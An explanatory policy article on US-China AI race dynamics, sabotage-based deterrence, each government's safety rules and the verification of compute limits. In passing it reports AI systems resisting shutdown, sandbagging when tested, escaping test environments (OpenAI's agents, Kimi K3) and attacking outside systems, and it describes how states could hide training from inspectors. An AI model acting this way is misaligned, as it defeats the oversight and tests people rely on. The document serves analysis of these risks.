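AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see progress only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a case in which each firm sees the other's capability L years late. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed then builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If pacing means moving at half of top speed (g = 0.5) and the lag is two years, that lead equals one year of progress at top speed. The rival cannot close it by racing, because both firms are then moving at the same speed.

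The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the figures used above and a discount rate of 15%, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 9% | 14.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

These lags look long because the example assumes that profits grow by only about 10% a year in a race. If every rate in the example, including the hazard rate, were ten times as high, the lag of 4.7 years would fall to less than six months. Embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has accepted would help by revealing progress before release. Neither government has offered the other anything similar, and whether either could do so without giving away secrets is a question about verification.

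*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, studies rivals that cannot restart once they stop. It shows that if news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. A firm gains nothing by stopping if its rival learns of it too late to stop as well. With good enough monitoring, every equilibrium ends with the firms stopping, but each would like to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped.

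Trust, which in this model means confidence that the rival is rational, also matters. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and doubling the odds that a rival is rational cuts that probability to roughly a quarter of what it was. A Chinese official who took Trump's remark about winning literally might doubt that Washington would ever stop, and in this model that doubt alone could keep China racing.

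### When there is no time to respond

Tan's model seems to contradict these results, because in it a shared disaster does not affect the decision to deploy first. Tan attributes a similar contrast with the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues to timing, since their model describes a choice made before the race begins and his describes one made during it.

Tan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what happens after a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind can still race and so make its rival regret breaking away, whereas in Tan's, if one state deploys first and keeps control, the other cannot punish it.

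Both could be right about different stages of the same race. While progress is gradual and a lead of a few months is not decisive, the prospect of a response can support restraint. Near the end, a state might think that one last push would win the race. Tan warns that verification could slow the race during development but leave a dangerous "breakout" stage just before deployment. If each side expects the other to break out then, the threat of future racing becomes a weaker deterrent earlier too, because each side has less future cooperation to lose.

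Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to end civilization, will not slow the race, because the prize for winning will be as large as before. The incident with OpenAI's agents is a partial counterexample. It helped persuade the head of a leading laboratory to call for slower progress, though his plan depends on others joining. Tan cites research by Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient and so less willing to invest in reducing it. That would weaken pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where patience makes racing less attractive if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold.

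One of Tan's two proposed remedies is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice D, the cost of ruin, to cover the harm to both players. Tan thinks this would deter reckless deployment even though nobody could collect after an extinction. That is more plausible for companies than for superpowers, which no court could force to pay even for a smaller disaster.

The other remedy is for the winner to share its prize. With the numbers used earlier, the winner would have to give away about 49% of its gains to remove the temptation across the whole "suicide region". A state with decisive power over its rival could refuse to share, so the promise would need some other guarantee.

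### Deterrence by sabotage

Racing is a poor way to punish a rival, because it also endangers the side that punishes. Sabotage would instead stop the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of sabotage could restrain AI projects the way fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The argument starts with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, the state's survival is in danger. If the rival keeps control, the state faces an opponent it cannot resist. Either way, the state has reason to disable the project before it is finished. A government that understands this should avoid starting a project that others would see as a bid for dominance.

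*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalating attacks on a rival's AI projects, from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. The threat of such attacks might be enough to make states police themselves. This would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. If only one side's projects are vulnerable, the other side has little reason to hold back.

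The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma give an idea of how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter racing. A state gets 1 from mutual restraint and 1.5 from racing alone. If successful sabotage would leave it with 0 instead, it will prefer mutual restraint when the chance of successful sabotage is more than one in three.

But deterrence also depends on not attacking states that hold back. If racing brings a 50% chance of sabotage, its expected payoff is 0.75. A state that holds back but still has a 25% chance of being attacked by mistake also gets 0.75, so it gains nothing by holding back. Better intelligence therefore strengthens deterrence by helping states detect projects that break the rules and avoid attacking those that do not.

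What should trigger an attack is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". In one of their scenarios, an American crash program outpaces China and keeps control of self-improving AI. Beijing condemns the program as a grave escalation, even though it produces neither superintelligence nor a new weapon. So the trigger is the attempt to gain a monopoly, which is harder to recognize than a missile launch.

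Neither government has said what lead by the other it would refuse to tolerate. Satellites can detect a large data center under construction, but not when a company starts using an existing one to automate its research.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss several objections to deterrence, including that it works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. They quote a warning from nuclear strategy that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". A Chinese leader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would see an attack on a data center as unprovoked aggression and might retaliate. An American president who did not believe China would attack would go ahead with the project.

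Accidents could cause similar mistakes. If AI agents can attack outside systems without instructions, as OpenAI's did, China might mistake a runaway American agent in one of its data centers for deliberate sabotage. The incident channel would let the two countries explain such an event, but the victim would still have to believe the explanation.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that a race also raises the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this but still count escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence. The reply is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that deterrence is safer than an agreement to slow down.

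*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these led to a nuclear war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, the Allies were already fighting Germany, and North Korea was far weaker than the United States and built its bomb anyway. The sabotaged programs also had not been deterred, so these cases offer little evidence about whether a threat would restrain a nuclear power as strong as China or the United States.

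Even successful deterrence might not last. Better chips and algorithms will probably reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, which would make projects easier to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite an argument that a long standoff could make AI less safe, because each side would want systems that strongly favored it and policed its rival.

Sabotage might work better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has outlined how the threat of destroying data centers could support cooperation between the United States and China. If the two governments agreed in advance on what counted as a breach, each would know better which projects would provoke an attack. They would still need a way to tell a real breach from a false alarm.

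## Do China and Western states see the same dangers?

Threats and agreements both depend on what governments believe. A state decides how careful to be based on the risk it sees, and it must also guess what risk its rival sees. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that fear a loss of control can pause together, but they race if each wrongly thinks the other is unworried. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects leaders without better information to "assume the worst" and conclude that the other side is giving up safety to win.

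A rule that delays a country's own best companies is better evidence of what its government fears than a speech is, because the government gives up much more by imposing the rule.

### Chinese leaders and officials

In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that one of the four main parts of Xi's speech dealt with AI safety. Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, and wanted AI to stay "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which reads as a complaint about American export controls.

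Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use fake recordings and automated accounts to divide the public, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. He also thought that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development. At the same time, Beijing was dismissing American calls to slow down, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

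Some Chinese scientists go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their warnings, including one from Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The institute had a reason to look for encouraging statements, and a collection of them cannot show how common the view is. AI Safety in China reported that a major think tank with ties to the Chinese state has acknowledged that AGI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

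### The safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official account of what Chinese regulators worry about. The standards committee TC260 writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has revised it every year.

In the 2024 version, the committee did not rule out that a future AI could acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made preventing a loss of control one of its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival. The committee also acknowledged that open models would help criminals train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment considered this acknowledgement significant but found the remedy unsatisfying, because the committee only called for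 better assessment of how flaws spread from open models. The 2025 version also added a discussion of falling demand for traditional labor.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) relies less on imagined futures and more on reported events. Its examples include models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example matches the behavior of OpenAI's agents that summer. In the preface, the committee writes that AI is already showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control.

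The same framework makes innovation and development the "first priority". It proposes research on common rules for catastrophic risks, but it also lists foreign export controls as a risk to the supply of chips and software. So a Chinese official can cite it to support either cooperation on loss of control or a complaint about American policy.

Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar of AI law, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance companies do not have to follow, though regulators can judge companies against it.

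### Binding rules and the safety network

China's binding rules mostly address other dangers. Companies must register public chatbots and assess their security, largely to keep out forbidden content. A recent regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But AI Safety in China found that the new AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements.

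China's rules do not require frontier models to undergo regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government", according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan summarized in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that, after issuing its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration preferred to update the framework yearly rather than introduce new binding law.

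This might mean that Beijing cares less about loss of control than about content and children, or that regulators do not yet know what to require. There are some signs of change. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety. AI Safety in China reported that the government-linked academy has widened its tests to include frontier risks, after its 2025 benchmark update reported only hallucinations. In August a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research for a broader AI law.

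The China AI Safety and Development Association (also translated as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network) is a more ambiguous sign. It began in February 2025, the same week the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Its members include Tsinghua University and two research bodies with direct government ties. That July it held the first plenary on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

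In China Focus, Li cites a description of the network as a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute. The network is therefore less like Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own testers, than its founders suggest.

### Companies and researchers

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 models.

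The 3.6% share is low partly because the firm counted every release since 2021. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, counted companies instead and found that five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year. Neither count includes unpublished tests, which DeepSeek reportedly runs. Without a matching count for American companies, the 3.6% figure doesn't establish that Chinese companies are unusually secretive.

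Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, suggests that Chinese developers neglect catastrophic risks because their most immediate worry is breaking a rule on politically sensitive content, which could ruin their business. Dealing with a catastrophe that may never happen is easier to put off. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and ByteDance are exceptions. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. It released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and ByteDance has created a safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

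Chinese research on AI safety has grown faster than disclosure. Concordia AI counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety, including work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the figures behind the often-quoted 60% rise, from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026.

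That comparison uses only two individual months. If papers appear at random around an underlying rate, counts of 36 and 57 give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 140% for growth in that rate. A longer comparison is more reliable. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, so output almost quadrupled in two years. The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28.

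But Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown, so safety's share of it may not have risen. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten. The writer Nick Corvino says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". The numbers show that many Chinese scientists take the subject seriously, but they are weak evidence about the government, which does not have to act on what the scientists find.

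### The United States

American policy changed direction twice between January 2025 and June 2026. After President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, his administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. By December, the international network of safety institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name.

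In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. According to Xiao, they cover cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use, and they promote tests of frontier models in cooperation with companies. Xiao sees this as a sign that the two governments are converging.

The US and Chinese governments both worry about hackers, criminals and terrorists. Judging by Trump's statements, they also both reject Dario Amodei's call for slower progress, so their views are closer to each other's than to his. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

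Each government also sees the other's AI as a danger. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Fear of a rival's AI gives a state a reason to build better AI of its own, whereas the fear that any AI might escape is a reason to hold back.

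Lee, who works at an American group that studies technological competition, sees a deeper difference. Americans argue about safety and how fast AI should advance when nobody can fully test it, while the Chinese, in her view, argue about control and speed. The security agencies want to keep the party's control over information and social order, and Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". The economic ministries want people to use AI as quickly as possible. One official target is for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials and scientists who work on frontier risk have much less power than either camp.

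Her account fits the order of topics in Chen Yixin's essay and the pattern of binding rules. It fits the latest framework less well, because that framework discusses models that resist shutdown. Her account may also overstate the influence of the American debate, since most advocates of slowing down are company employees and the president has rejected their argument.

### Europe, Britain and the rules compared

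The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice treats loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

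| | Testing before release | Incident reports | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies assess public services, mostly for content; no regular red-teaming of frontier models | Regulators rely on developers to report in time; a national standard on AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly | Companies release them freely; guidance on their risks is not binding |
| United States | The 2026 order promotes tests in cooperation with companies | A 2025 California law requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state | Officials have considered security reviews |
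| European Union | The law requires tests of models with systemic risk | The law requires reports of serious incidents | The law waives some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk |

Few frontier models come from Europe, so these rules mostly burden foreign companies. That makes them weaker evidence of fear than the same rules would be in the United States or China.

Britain at first relied on voluntary cooperation instead of law, and its AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with their developers. Like the United States, Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The institute produces some of the best public evidence on Chinese models. In August 2026 it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed one of its testing environments, so Chinese models now raise some of the same concerns about control as American ones.

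The sharpest practical disagreement is over open models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it or repair every copy. TC260 acknowledges both problems but also criticizes closed models, because outsiders cannot audit their safety rules. Chinese developers add that open models help defenders, as one did in July after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

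China allows its companies to publish the weights of their AI models. That would be hard to defend if the government thought the companies were close to building an AI that could escape. This suggests that the government does not think so yet, or that it values the influence open models bring more than it fears the risk.

### Surveys and war games

Ordinary people in China and the United States differ more than their governments do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos recruits people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The question was also about products, and someone who likes AI translation can still fear superintelligence, so the 44-point gap is weak evidence about support for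 a joint pause. A more useful experiment would give Chinese and American experts the same scenario and tell a randomly chosen group of them that the rival country had paused. This would show whether they prefer to pause when the rival does, as in a trust dilemma, or to keep going, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

War games come closer to the decision itself. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and got firmer rules a year later. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the exercise's lead facilitators, draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

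They found that AI could destabilize the game's world well before anyone built the most powerful systems, and that the need for huge amounts of compute gave a few players most of the influence. They also warned of risks ranging from disinformation, which is already a problem, to existential catastrophe.

These are the facilitators' impressions. They did not run a controlled experiment, for example by randomly assigning some groups a higher risk of catastrophe to see whether those groups cooperated more. The games also cannot show what Beijing believes, because a Western player in the role of China acts on a Western idea of China. If that idea is too suspicious, the game will produce a race that real Chinese leaders might have avoided. The exercise is better evidence of how people behave when they have to guess a rival's intentions, as both governments do.

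### Sincerity and strategy

Many Western analysts doubt that China is sincere about AI safety. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who point to China's history of bad faith in military talks and arms control, and who expect Beijing to use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. At the only round of US-China AI talks under Biden, in Geneva in 2024, diplomats led the Chinese delegation instead of technical experts. Other critics think China is seeking influence. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington regard as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and AI supply chains.

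ChinaFile also gives the opposing argument that AI has changed enormously since the Biden years and China has paid more attention to its risks as a result. The yearly revisions of the safety framework support this, as do the guidelines on agents, which deal with practical failures and so seem unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners.

Chinese analysts, in turn, are suspicious of American motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese experts who ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework. Others argue that a country truly worried about frontier AI would regulate its own companies first. Amodei's plan, which combines slower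 progress with continued limits on chips for China, did not reassure them. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su said Beijing is "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms.

Both suspicions can be correct even if the fear is sincere. A government can believe that AI may escape control and still use that belief to gain influence or hold back a rival. Cooperation depends on whether the government would give something up to reduce the danger.

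Evidence of sincerity is useful only if an insincere government would be unlikely to produce it. Imagine an American official who thinks Beijing is equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic. Suppose a sincere government would publish a safety framework with a probability of 90%, and a strategic one, which also wants to look responsible, with a probability of 80%. Seeing the framework then raises the official's confidence in Beijing's sincerity from 50% to

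0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that Beijing delays a leading Chinese model for safety reasons, and that a sincere government would do this with a probability of 30% and a strategic one with a probability of 5%. The official's confidence that Beijing is sincere rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or 86%. If sincere governments always showed restraint and strategic ones never did, the delay would be enough to justify American restraint in the trust dilemma with a threshold of 55%, but the framework would not. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a third edition of the framework persuades few skeptics. A lack of such action also proves little. Without a delay, confidence falls only to 42%, because most sincere governments would not have ordered one either.

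Several things that outsiders could observe would be strong evidence in this sense:

- a binding rule that holds back a country's own best models
- the publication of test results that embarrass a leading national company
- safety policies that stay the same when export controls become tighter or looser
- internal documents that treat loss of control as seriously as the ones written for foreigners.

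Neither government has shown much willingness to sacrifice other interests to reduce the risks of frontier AI. Beijing's content rules show that it can place heavy burdens on its companies when it cares enough, but it has not done so for frontier risks. Chen Yixin, in an essay in a Chinese cybersecurity journal, put political stability first. Washington's export controls deprive American chipmakers of sales, but they don't show concern about safety, because a government that cared only about winning the AI race would adopt the same controls.

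The incident channel could soon provide better evidence of whether the two sides see the same dangers. A government seeking only a strategic advantage would still use it to complain about the other side's accidents. Reporting an accident in one of its own laboratories would be stronger evidence of concern, because the government would be warning its rival by revealing something embarrassing.

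## Can each side check that the other keeps its promises?

Beijing and Washington would have less need to guess at each other's sincerity if each could check what the other was doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine three claims that a rival might want to check about a country:

- The country has declared all its AI chips and where they are.
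- It has not used them for a training run above an agreed size.
- It really ran a safety test on the model it named, and it reported the true result.

They chose these claims mainly because researchers have some idea of how to check them. A better agreement might allow frontier AI only with a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they thought the science of AI safety was too immature for that, so they used the size of a training run as a rough measure of danger. A country could obey a limit on training and still make a smaller model dangerous by improving it afterward.

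Checking any of these claims starts with the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. They also think spying alone cannot reliably show which computations a rival is running, so verification requires the rival's cooperation.

### A compute limit in chips and weeks

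Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare proposed treaties that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. To see what such a limit means in practice, take Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose that training uses 40% of that speed. In a week of 604,800 seconds, one chip then performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

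A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 41,000 chip-weeks, for example 10,000 chips running for about four weeks. The table shows how long undeclared sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit.

| Undeclared site | Power | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 41 weeks | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 4 weeks | 41 weeks | 8 years | 79 years |
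| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 weeks | 41 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks | 41 weeks |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. Stricter compute limits are harder to check this way, because a site just below that size could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year, but would need eight years to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.

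A limit on training compute also has to become stricter over time to prevent the same capabilities. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years. The smallest site that could break the limit within a year would shrink from about 8,000 H100s to the equivalent of 900. Chips also need less energy for the same computation each year, so the site's power demand would fall from 8 MW to about 0.35 MW.

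Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000, at 30% higher cost. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. If the run took 30% longer instead, the 20 sites together would exceed even a limit of 10²⁷ operations in about a year.

Nobody knows how many chips a state could hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think others could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in four weeks, but only if one government controlled them all, which is very unlikely.

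### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines. A registry could record each chip when it left the factory and again whenever it changed hands. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set one up in less than a year. The registry would show who owned the chips and where they should be, but not how they were being used. It would also miss older chips unless their owners declared them.

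Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to be unable to make frontier chips for some years. But they do not discuss how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was tracking its own chips honestly. A registry would have to include Chinese factories as well as the Taiwanese and Korean ones that supply American companies.

Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and estimating its distance from how quickly it replies. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to four years. The estimate is imprecise, and it is worthless if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

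*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes simpler checks on chips that American companies sell abroad. Officials could ask buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice and audit how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. The paper presents these checks as a way to test methods for a wider agreement. They would test the technology better than the politics, because China would get no matching right to inspect American chips.

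Satellites can look for data centers without permission from the country below. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In the study behind the 10 MW figure, an automatic classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not involve anyone trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide 10,000 chips in one place but would find it difficult to hide 100,000.

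Electricity records can help investigators find data centers, which draw nearly the same power day and night, although cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines do too. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers draw more than 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check each one. But a site with 100 chips uses no more power than a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a cheating government would be very unlikely to allow.

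Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically possible immediately, though politically difficult. They recommend focusing on chips instead of buildings because more than 80% of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some data centers held classified government computers that foreign inspectors would not be allowed near.

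### Checking what the chips do

Knowing where every chip is would not show whether anyone was training a forbidden model, because training a model and running a finished one (inference) both consist of simple arithmetic.

Training requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can answer text requests on a small group of chips. Inspectors could therefore restrict training by allowing fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They would not need to see the developer's code, and Scher and Thiergart thought the method could be ready within a year. But the slow connections might also prevent legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around the limits.

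Power meters are less intrusive but easier to fool. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a state could make training look like inference by accepting a slowdown of about 20%. Inspectors could detect cheating more reliably if they briefly saw the code while the site ran an approved task. They could record the task's pattern of power use and later look only for departures from it.

For more detail, a checker could repeat some of the work. The developer would keep a record of its training data, its settings and regular snapshots of the model. The checker would choose parts of the run at random, repeat them on a trusted computer and compare the results. If 2% of the record were false, repeating 100 parts would expose at least one false part with a probability of

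1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Scher and Thiergart expected this to take one to five years to develop. One difficulty is that an honest repetition may give slightly different results.

Repeating the declared work would not show that the chips had done nothing else. For that, the checker has to add up all the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Even a 5% gap at a declared site with 100,000 H100s would leave the capacity of 5,000 chips unexplained, enough to perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, or six times a limit of 10²⁵. Honest developers can also be hard to audit, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run reported as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

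To confirm a safety test, the checker has to know that the tested model is the one the developer uses, without either side seeing the other's secrets. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that lets approved code work on data nobody can read. Scher and Thiergart thought this nearly solved the problem in theory, but they doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a powerful state. Even a genuine result can mislead if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual.

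### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six verification methods that work in parallel, three using hardware and three depending on people, because no single method is reliable enough. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed. The preparation times in the table combine judgments from this paper, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues.

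| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A log of what each chip did | Both sides must trust the chip's makers | Some exist; two to five years for better ones |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | Nobody has shown that the analysis works against a determined cheat | Perhaps months for simple devices |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work explains all the activity | Needs a trusted site for repeating work | One to five years for the repetition |
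| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that staff know about | Those involved may be few and loyal | Little |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie convincingly | Little |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Hard to prove to others | Already in use |

The layers that depend on people are useful because a large secret project needs skilled staff. Scher and Thiergart count only hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or to the design and production of its chips. Monitors could ask what those people were working on, though this would intrude somewhat on their privacy. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners could face severe punishment, and an American one could face prosecution if the project was classified. Baker and colleagues therefore study how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

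Six layers of verification catch more violations if they fail independently. If each layer has a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures are unrelated, at least one will catch it 98% of the time. If the three hardware layers always fail together, and the other three also fail together but independently of the hardware, the figure drops to 75%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. Taps and sensors may both rely on the same trusted site for analysis, and a government that can frighten its staff into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

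The scheme is also designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A site with 1,000 H100s could break a limit of 10²⁴ in four weeks, so the strictest proposed limit would need closer monitoring.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centers compute are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort, even if developers can train models across many small sites and algorithms improve quickly. They think rules on AI in weapons would still be hard to verify by then. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were still in research and development. These included meters on chips, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

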